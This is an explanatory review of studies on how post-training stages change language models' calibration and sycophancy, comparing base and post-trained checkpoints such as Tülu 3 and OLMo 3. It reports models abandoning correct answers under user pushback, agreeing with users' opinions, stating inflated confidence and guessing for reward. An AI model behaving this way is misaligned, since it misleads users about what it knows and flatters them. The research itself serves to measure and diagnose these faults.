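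Benchmark scores, however, affect a model only through its developers, who choose training data, rewards and checkpoints with the scores in mind. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but says that they encourage guessing. The argument doesn't show how strong that influence is, and developers can work against it, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3 to abstain. The argument applies most directly to the simplest form of RLVR, which uses the same scoring rule as a training reward. There, a model that has already learned to abstain earns less reward on average than it would by guessing, whenever a guess has some chance of being right.

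The incentive to guess is also different from an incentive to be overconfident. A model could guess at every question, state 20% confidence in the guesses that are right 20% of the time, and lose nothing under binary grading. This grading discourages declining to answer and giving answers too vague for a grader to accept, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. Loss of calibration doesn't follow from penalising "I don't know" like an error, although the summary published with *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by Vempala, one of the paper's authors, says it does. In the A, B and C example, sampled confidence rises above accuracy even though "I don't know" isn't a possible answer, because giving the likeliest answer more often earns more reward.

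For the same reason, a penalty for errors would not restore calibration in the sampling sense. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. Answer A, with its 60% chance of being right, has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, while B's is −0.4 and C's is −0.8. The best policy is to answer A every time, which gives a sampled confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. The penalty can instead produce what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, in which a model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when it isn't. Testing for this requires varying the threshold and checking whether the model's abstentions change with it.

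## Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training in its 2023 technical report, more than two years before Nakkiran and colleagues published their theory. Using a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, OpenAI plotted the probability the model assigned to each of the options A to D against how often options given that probability were correct. For the base model the two matched almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. For the post-trained model the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. Papers on calibration still cite these plots, but they cover only one model, one exam and one measure of confidence. OpenAI released neither version's weights, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison with other questions or prompts.

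Other developers do release both versions of their models, and the current evidence comes from those pairs.

### Fifty answers to each question

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory with over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models got them wrong (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five answered examples to show the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They sampled 50 replies to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed in meaning. The model scored a point if its most common answer was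 right.

Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. This held on all four question sets, for both phrase and sentence replies, and even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones, which fits the theory, since it doesn't tie calibration to how much a model knows.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. A model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be. If it gave the same answer all 50 times to every question, its confidence would always be 100%, and its calibration error would equal the share of questions it got wrong. So a model can be more overconfident on hard questions, and it can look better calibrated just because it has become more accurate.

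Step-by-step reasoning disturbed calibration even in base models, making them underconfident on mathematics. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems. A model can be accurate and still underconfident because confidence here is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 50 replies reach the right total and the other 20 make different mistakes. Confidence is 60%, yet the most common answer is right. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy approaches 100% and the model looks badly underconfident. A single reply is still wrong 40% of the time, so the underconfidence applies only to the majority vote.

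The theory's explanation is that a model about to reason at length can't yet tell what answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a GSM8K question alone. Models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted well and poorly calibrated where it predicted badly, which was mostly in the reasoning runs. This correlation matches the theory's prediction, although there are only fifteen combinations of model and style, and the reasoning runs account for most of the contrast.

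The study's before-and-after comparison is flawed because the researchers wrapped the post-trained models' prompts in each model's chat template but gave the base models plain text. Some of the difference could come from the prompt format.

### Separating the training from the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, pulled these two influences apart. They took six pairs of base and post-trained models and ran each post-trained model on MMLU twice, once with the plain prompt they had given the base model and once with its chat template. Confidence came from the probabilities of the answer letters. These are the ECEs:

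| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training added about 0.13 and the template about 0.03. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template, so the worse calibration was not caused by lower accuracy on the exam.

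The two 4-billion-parameter models strongly influence the averages. For Llama 3.1 8B the template did nearly as much damage as the training, and for the 70B version it did slightly more. The wording also changed with the template. The plain prompt introduces a multiple-choice question "with answer", while the chat version has a user tell the model to answer it. Kim and Kang found that wording alone can change token probabilities substantially, so the 0.03 should be attributed to the whole change of prompt. Still, the prompt accounts for a small part of the total in this test, which makes it less likely that the prompt explains most of what Nakkiran and colleagues found with a different measure.

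Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, got the same result from three pairs of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests covering school science, MMLU and common sense. ECE computed from answer probabilities rose in all nine combinations of model pair and test, from an average of 0.049 to 0.132. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, accuracy barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%, but the entropy of the model's probabilities fell from 0.43 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over the options and 0 means everything on one option. Exponential tilting would produce this kind of sharpening, but the comparison doesn't prove that reward training caused it.

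### Keeping the answers fixed

Multiple-choice tests list the candidate answers, which most users don't do. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared base and post-trained models on free-form trivia and again found the base models better calibrated. They then used the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. The post-trained model answers a question, the base model processes the question and answer, and the confidence score is the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens.

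On TriviaQA this cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B. The answers, and therefore the accuracy, are identical in both measurements, so the difference in ECE comes only from the confidence. However, a base model will assign lower probability to phrasing it wouldn't have produced itself, and when the original scores are too high, almost anything that lowers them reduces the ECE.

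The same experiments suggest that, on TriviaQA, post-training mostly inflated the models' confidence rather than destroying information about which answers were right. As a benchmark, Tan, Yang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities with a single number fitted to labelled answers. After rescaling, the post-trained models' probabilities had about the same Brier scores as the base models' ratings of the same answers (0.170 against 0.172 for Llama). A single number could not have closed the gap if the post-trained models had lost much of the information. The correction worked less well across question sets. For Llama, ECE was about 0.09 higher on average when the researchers fitted the temperature on one set and applied it to another.

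The base models' ratings were still poorly calibrated on two harder sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, where the ECE had roughly halved but remained between 0.21 and 0.32. An average over tokens is a crude measure of confidence in an answer, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first.

Figures from these papers are only roughly comparable. Post-trained Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE on MMLU of 0.059 in Proskurina and colleagues' tests, 0.107 in those of Tan, Yang and colleagues, and 0.118 or 0.167 in the table above, depending on the template, although the weights and the exam are the same each time. The studies agree on the direction of the change when they measure confidence by token probability.

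### Answers in the assistant's turn

People usually ask a chatbot how sure it is after it has answered, so the answer is already in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the answer's position affects the model's confidence in it. They showed post-trained models an MMLU question with an answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and measured confidence in that answer in three ways. They asked the model for a percentage, asked it to choose one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", or asked it whether the answer was correct and measured the probability it assigned to "true" (called P(True)).

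Models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points for stated percentages, 27 for the labels and 16 for P(True). The effect varied a great deal between models, with stated percentages rising by 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 8 to 22 points, and on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without listed options, though a few of those differences were close to zero.

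In the main test, the researchers attributed all four options for each question to the model in turn, so at least three of the answers presented as its own were ones it hadn't picked. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. The average total was between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, for answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message. The models were overconfident in both cases, and more so when the answers were attributed to them.

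Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They interpret it as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model trusts an answer because it assumes it had good reason to produce it. But the model may simply have learned that text in the assistant's position tends to be correct, since the assistant's answers in SFT conversations are mostly right. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also changes the wording along with the position, because the requests for a percentage or a label refer to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

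The researchers contrast their result with sycophancy, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. But the user's message in this test only displays an answer, without suggesting that the user believes it, so the result is weak evidence of how a model reacts to a user's opinion.

The study also doesn't compare the bias before and after post-training, because the base models have no assistant's turn and it didn't stage a conversation for them in plain text, as Karpathy did in his lecture. It is still unknown whether post-training created the bias or a base model would show the same one towards any speaker it was imitating. The finding is still useful, because moving the answer into the user's message, without changing the weights, cut the average ECE from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for labels.

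### Base models asked for a number

The same tables show that the base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, and that post-training made it worse in this test. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models for their confidence, the average ECE was 0.39 for percentages and 0.34 for labels, compared with 0.06 when they used the probabilities of the answer letters. P(True), which also relies on a token probability, had an ECE of 0.10. The post-trained models did worse on all three, at 0.61, 0.50 and 0.29 with the template and the answer in the assistant's turn.

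Proskurina and colleagues asked each model about only one answer, the option to which it had assigned the highest probability. The ECE of stated confidence was again high in base models, averaging 0.31, but here post-training lowered the average to 0.25, and the ECE fell in six of the nine combinations. The base models' average stated confidence was below their accuracy in eight of the nine combinations, whereas people usually complain about overconfidence.

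Llama 3.1 8B makes it fairly clear what is going on:

| Question set | Base: stated confidence | Base: accuracy | Post-trained: stated confidence | Post-trained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 49% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Common sense | 47% | 71% | 91% | 76% |
| MMLU | 48% | 64% | 92% | 68% |

Average confidence stayed just under 50% for the base model and just over 90% for the post-trained model, regardless of how difficult the questions were. On school science, the higher figure was much closer to the model's actual accuracy, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.33 to 0.09. On MMLU it was further from the actual accuracy, and ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.24. The lower ECE on school science is by definition an improvement in calibration, but it depended on the questions being easy.

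This also explains much of why the two studies disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, so only a quarter of the answers were right, and a general rise in stated confidence was almost bound to increase the error. Proskurina and colleagues asked about answers that were right 57% to 85% of the time. The base models' confidence had room to rise there, so the same change could reduce the error.

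None of this contradicts the theory, which doesn't cover stated percentages. Base models are generally calibrated when confidence is measured by token probabilities on multiple-choice tests, or by repeated sampling when the model answers directly, but not when it is measured by stated confidence or by sampling after long reasoning on mathematics problems.

### Which part of post-training?

Giving both versions of a model the same prompt lets us attribute a difference in calibration to post-training, but not to any one stage of it. Comparing model families doesn't help much to separate the stages. Post-training raised ECE by 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B and by 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B, but those models differ in size, developer, data and training recipe, and six pairs are far too few to work out which of these mattered.

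The two endpoints also give only the net change. If SFT raised the ECE by 0.05 and preference optimisation raised it by 0.15, the net change would be 0.20. It would also be 0.20 if one stage raised the ECE by 0.30 and a later one lowered it by 0.10. A developer who wanted to fix the problem would need to know which had happened. Researchers also can't use a finished assistant that has been through both SFT and reward training to test the theory's division between them. Nakkiran and colleagues could test it only in model families with a checkpoint saved between the two stages, such as one descended from Mistral 7B.

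## Tracing overconfidence and sycophancy stage by stage

A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI has done this for OLMo 3 and for Tülu 3, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, and Hugging Face has done it for SmolLM3. Tülu 3's post-training stages are SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and each checkpoint adds one stage to the previous one. If a habit is missing after SFT and present after DPO, something in the DPO stage produced it.

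Each stage still combines data, a training objective and a length of training, so their effects are hard to separate. But these developers also publish their recipes and most of their training data, so a researcher can search a stage's data for examples of the habit, or repeat the stage with different data and see whether the habit returns. A researcher who has only a finished model's weights can do neither.

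### Confident errors from checkpoint to checkpoint

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the four checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with at least 95% confidence.

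| Checkpoint | Confident wrong answers | Confident right answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose at every stage. DPO added the most (363), while SFT produced the largest proportional increase, from a much lower starting count. The number of correct answers above the 95% confidence threshold also grew. After the final stage, the model gave about four times as many confident answers as the base model, and the share of them that were wrong had roughly tripled.

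Even that share needs careful interpretation, because a geometric mean of 95% is not a 95% chance of being right. An answer of three tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of only 0.86 as a whole, so a well-calibrated model could be wrong 14% of the time on three-token answers at the threshold. No single row of the table therefore proves overconfidence, but the steady rise is better evidence because the answers averaged between two and four tokens at every stage.

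The paper's other figures are less reliable. Its headline claim is that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35 across five model families. The 35 comes from Qwen3 8B, whose confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768, but two other tables give 92 and 924 for that model, a tenfold rise. For Mistral 7B, one table shows accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% with post-training, while a breakdown of the same questions by source shows it rising on both halves. The ECE figures disagree too. Llama 3.1's base model, where the Tülu 3 series starts, has 63 confident errors in that series but 38 and 23 elsewhere, and dividing 852 by these figures gives multiples from 14 to 37. The direction of change along Tülu 3 is more reliable than any of the multiples because it comes from one table and one procedure.

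The step from base to SFT may also include a change of prompt. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat template from three finished models, confident errors fell by 47% for Mistral 7B, 59% for Qwen3 8B and 83% for Llama 3 8B. By their own counts, this removed about two thirds of the rise over the base model for Qwen3 and about six sevenths for Llama 3, which is evidence against their conclusion that the weights account for most of the rise. The plain prompt also lacked the two worked examples that the base models had received, so even this test changed two things at once. This problem affects the later steps along Tülu 3 less, because those comparisons are between post-trained checkpoints.

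The same count on an older family gave 186 confident errors for the base model, Mistral 7B, 13 for an SFT version of it, and 655 for Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained from the SFT version with DPO. The drop to 13 reflects the format of the SFT model's answers rather than an improvement from SFT. The SFT model answered in sentences of ten to twelve tokens where the base model gave only a name, and the connecting words in a sentence usually have plausible alternatives, which lower the average probability. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT model had 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

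Huang and colleagues also report the entropy of the first token's probabilities, which doesn't depend on the reply's length. In this family, it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 and then to 0.7. But a model that opened every reply with "The" would score near zero even if its probabilities were spread across many different answers. The measure is more informative for Tülu 3, whose short answers leave little room for preamble. Tülu 3's entropy fell from 3.6 to 2.8, 2.2 and 1.9.

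Nakkiran and colleagues used a sampling method that avoids the length problem. They found better calibration after SFT than after DPO on the Mistral and Zephyr checkpoints, as their theory predicts. The Tülu 3 figures fit the theory for DPO. They may conflict with it for SFT, but obscure trivia may not resemble the sample conversations closely enough for the theory to apply.

### Sycophancy on three benchmarks

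The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so preference optimisation teaches the model to produce such responses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on the checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using three benchmarks that define sycophancy differently.

SycEval measures the share of rebuttals that turn a model's right answer to a mathematical or medical question into a wrong one. Each rebuttal names a wrong answer, either without support or backed by a claim to expertise, an invented argument or a fabricated journal article. An older set of questions from Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with a user's opinions. The user describes themselves and their views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which of two positions the model supports.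 A model that ignored the user's description would agree about half the time. ELEPHANT covers requests for advice, and a language model judges whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
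| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finished with RLVR. SmolLM3's developers used a variant of DPO, then merged the resulting weights with those of an earlier checkpoint specialised in long documents, so the model's last column doesn't reflect a further stage of training.

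At the SFT checkpoint, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered four and left one unchanged. Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary role.

That conclusion is reasonable for these models, but the 92% makes it look stronger than it is, because the scores don't start from zero. The figure comes from Tülu 3's score on opinions, which rose 12.7 points with SFT and another 7.2 with DPO, so DPO supplied over a third of the rise. The count of four in nine also depends on which measures are included. The ELEPHANT score averages four of the seven measures that the researchers collected from advice replies. One omitted measure, indirectness towards people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, rose by 15.7 points during Tülu 3's DPO stage.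 Averaging all seven would turn Tülu 3's slight fall into a slight rise and make the count five in nine.

SFT had opposite effects on different tests. Compared with the base models, the SFT checkpoints agreed more with users' opinions and scored much higher on ELEPHANT, but they gave in to pushback 8 to 18 points less often. The prompts may explain some of that drop. The base models had no chat template, so Yang and colleagues wrote the exchange out as plain text. When the rebuttal followed an answer, they ended the text with "Revised Answer:", which invites a change. The prompts for the post-trained checkpoints had no such cue. The ELEPHANT comparison is limited because only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent enough to count.

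With SmolLM3, even whether SFT raises or lowers how often the model gives in to pushback depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. Its developers inserted a mid-training stage on reasoning data between pretraining and SFT. The base model gave in 65.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after SFT. The rate after SFT was therefore lower than in the base model but more than twice the rate after mid-training. On opinions, the two stages had the opposite effects, with mid-training raising agreement to 96.1% and SFT lowering it to 91.8%.

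The claim that SFT determines how sycophantic a model becomes fits OLMo 3 least well. Its scores rose after SFT on all three benchmarks, by 7.4 points on pushback, 13.9 on opinions and 2.9 on advice. Most of the rise on opinions (11.7 points) came during RLVR, after preference optimisation. The rise on pushback came entirely from mathematics, where the rate went from 46.9% to 60.6%, while on medical questions it fell from 86.7% to 81.6%.

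Even if a model picks up a habit during SFT, the habit may have originated in another model's preference optimisation. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, stronger models wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference optimisation themselves.

### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, but a rerun on OpenAI's base models the following year found little or no such agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers disagree about base models because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" placed before a question. The other is capitulation, in which the model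 drops an answer it has already given when the user objects.

They tested both on 13 checkpoints from five families, using multiple-choice questions. They also separated how strongly a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The firmness is a lead in log-odds:

lead = ln(probability of the model's answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer)

The user's suggested answer can win only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by at least the right answer's lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1 in log-odds, while its post-trained version gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A claim that shifts both models' log-odds by 2 toward the suggested answer changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's.

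Real models behaved much like this. Post-training multiplied the preferred answer's lead by between 2 and 20, depending on the model family and question set, without reducing the weight of claims in the prompt. The sharpening that raises confidence therefore also makes those claims less likely to change the answer. If a study counts only changed answers, this effect will look like independent judgment, even though the larger lead protects right and wrong answers equally from claims that contradict them.

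Every base model showed deference. For example, the base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, the result was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect has little to do with deference, though. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which option is correct, yet it influenced the models at least half as much as a professor's statement did.

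Capitulation followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while the post-trained checkpoints abandoned theirs more often at every level of certainty. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been most certain, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. In Tülu 3, the capitulation rate was highest after SFT, and DPO lowered it. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again from DPO to the final model.

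This does not necessarily contradict the SycEval results, where base models gave way to 59% to 78% of rebuttals. SycEval's rebuttals always name an alternative answer, and when the user did that in the study by Yao and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half of the questions. SycEval also presents half of its rebuttals in advance, as a note attached to the question. Such a note is a claim in the prompt, which does change base models' answers, so a single SycEval score mixes the two behaviours.

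Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 504 of them from pretraining. In their test, the model is given a short moral account and a prewritten assistant turn that judges the action "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then objects, states an opinion or makes a neutral remark. The neutral remark serves as a control because models also drop planted verdicts when there is no pressure to do so. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped the verdict after a neutral remark 46% of the time, which a test without that control would have counted as sycophancy.

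After subtracting the neutral rate, they found that most model lines already yielded to users before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion at first raised the chance of dropping the verdict by 24 percentage points. Within 2,000 steps of mid-training, the increase had grown to 59 points. In Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, it stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. The median size of the change from base to final model was 11 points, with some lines rising and others falling.

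The jump in OLMo 3 coincided with the addition of instruction-style data in mid-training. Its "base" model had therefore been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before the official SFT stage, so a habit that appears before post-training doesn't necessarily come from ordinary web pages. Planting the verdict probably also widens the gap with Yao and colleagues' results. Their models defended their own correct answers to factual questions, which is quite different from defending someone else's verdict on a moral question.

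Averages also don't show which questions make a model give way under pressure. Huang and Cai measured this for each of 240 moral accounts and tested how well earlier checkpoints predict the finished model's pattern, beyond what their unpressured answers already predict. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no help, OLMo 3 7B's pretraining checkpoints never scored above 0.15. For the Instruct version, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for another assistant trained from the same base. Post-training can therefore determine which questions make a model give way, even when it barely changes the average. These figures don't establish that DPO matters more than SFT, because a checkpoint saved late in training should resemble the finished model anyway.

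### Preference data without visible sycophancy

The clearest evidence that a DPO stage increases sycophancy also comes from OLMo 3 7B. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly and challenged the answers with 11 objections of varying force. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate held steady through RLVR.

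The DPO data doesn't obviously train the model to do this. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A search found 11 examples in which the user makes a factual correction. In these, the user typically asks for missing facts and both the preferred and the rejected response supply them.

The cause was the choice of models used to write the responses. For almost half of the data, the developers used Qwen3 32B for the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, so that OLMo 3 could learn from the difference in quality. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on the pushback test. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage from the same SFT checkpoint with altered data. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone brought the rate to 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, the rate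 fell to 0.6%, well below where it had started.

They then trained students on responses from 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Most of the effect seems to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. SFT on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that learn from good and bad examples increased it at least as much as DPO.

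Only the responses changed between the Qwen3 runs, so these experiments establish cause, which comparing released checkpoints can't do. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add some support in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They kept the preference data the same but penalised reliance on an internal signal of sycophancy, which reduced the sycophancy that models of 7 to 32 billion parameters picked up during DPO.

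DPO doesn't have this effect with all data. Blank and colleagues found that the rate fell slightly from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint to its DPO checkpoint. Tülu 3's developers had drawn responses from a pool of models and used a GPT model to judge them. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT checkpoint but replaced the responses with ones from the Qwen3 pair, the rate more than doubled.

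On the narrow question of what DPO did to surrender under pushback, the studies agree better than their titles suggest:

| Study | Tülu 3, SFT to DPO | OLMo, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | slight fall | 12% to 32% (OLMo 3) |
| Yang and colleagues | 50.9% to 45.1% | 60.5% to 63.8% (OLMo 3) |
| Yao and colleagues | fall | rise (OLMo 2) |

The direction of the change depends on the training recipe, and the choice of benchmark can explain much of the difference in size. Blank and colleagues used questions that the models reliably got right, and the SFT checkpoint seldom abandoned a correct answer, so capitulation had plenty of room to rise. On SycEval, which cites invented experts and journal articles, OLMo 3 already abandoned 60% of its correct answers at the SFT stage, which left less room for an increase. Huang and Cai compared the finished OLMo 3 Instruct with its base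 model and found that post-training slightly lowered capitulation. That is compatible with both results, because capitulation can rise during DPO and still end below the base model's level.

The same training stage can also reduce sycophancy on one benchmark and increase it on another. DPO made Tülu 3 give in less to pushback but agree more with users' opinions.

### The order of the stages

All these comparisons follow the developers' chosen order of training stages. DPO starts from a model that SFT has already taught to converse, and RLVR starts from one that DPO has already sharpened. The 231 confident errors that Tülu 3 gained in its last stage are therefore the effect of RLVR after DPO. Applying RLVR straight after SFT might have produced more or fewer.

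An earlier stage can also leave little room for a later one to increase sycophancy. SmolLM3 sided with users on 91.8% of opinion questions after SFT, so preference optimisation could have added at most 8.2 points, however sycophantic its data. The score didn't rise, but this is weak evidence of how the same data would affect a model that sided with users less often.

Some OLMo 3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. For these, Huang and Cai found that the base model's pattern of yielding predicted the finished model's with a score of 0.33 to 0.94. The score was at most 0.15 for the SFT-trained assistants they compared. Reinforcement learning alone can evidently leave much of a base model's pattern in place. The released checkpoints aren't enough to determine whether RLVR would have raised OLMo 3's agreement with opinions by 11.7 points without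 SFT and DPO first.

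## What human raters and reward models reward

The usual explanation for why RLHF makes a model sound confident is that raters tend to pick the more confident response, and the reward model passes this preference on to the language model. Each step needs its own evidence. Researchers can test the raters by having them choose between responses that differ in little but tone, since confident responses may also be longer or more accurate. They can test the reward model by scoring the same answer with and without a hedge. To show that the scores change the language model, they have to train it with different rewards and compare the results, much as Blank and colleagues did with preference data for sycophancy.

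### A penalty on doubt

In an early attempt to trace this route, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024, *Relying on the Unreliable*) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 for emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I think it's".

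They then searched the four datasets behind that reward model, one of them synthetic, for the same kinds of wording. Emphatic wording was slightly rarer in chosen texts than in rejected ones (2.72% against 2.95%), so raters showed no preference for it. Hedges were also rarer in chosen texts (4.47% against 5.02%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

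A model would learn to write "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" if raters liked certainty, but it learns to write "It's Nouakchott" if they only mark down doubt. If a model starts out using plain, emphatic and hedged answers equally often, applying the tilting formula to the scores above with β = 1 raises plain answers to 96% and lowers emphatic ones to 4% and hedged ones to 0.3%. Emphatic answers still outnumber hedged ones by about 15 to one. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found when they prompted GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to express their confidence: the base models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF versions used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

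Readers respond to plain and emphatic wording in much the same way. When 25 people saw only the openings of answers and chose whether to rely on them, they relied on 89% of the emphatic ones, 86% of the plain ones and just under 10% of the hedged ones. So a model that merely stops hedging will seem about as sure as one that uses emphatic phrases like "I'm certain". Discouraging those phrases wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the missing hedges.

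The openings contained no answers, so their reward scores can't show how the reward model rates a hedged wrong answer.

### How tone affects raters

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' responses. For each pair, a language model judged which response showed more of a given trait. Each trait's score, from −1 to 1, is its agreement with the votes beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the responses differed on that trait. Making "more confident statements" scored 0.10, among the five most favoured traits, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, among the five least favoured. The more confident response in a pair may simply be the one without a hedge, so these scores don't settle whether voters like emphasis.

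Preferences also depend on who is choosing and what they are discussing. Controlling for length, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that responses which expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often, but in PRISM, a collection of conversations on controversial subjects, responses that asserted a definite opinion won 8 points less often. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so these figures mostly concern advice and opinion.

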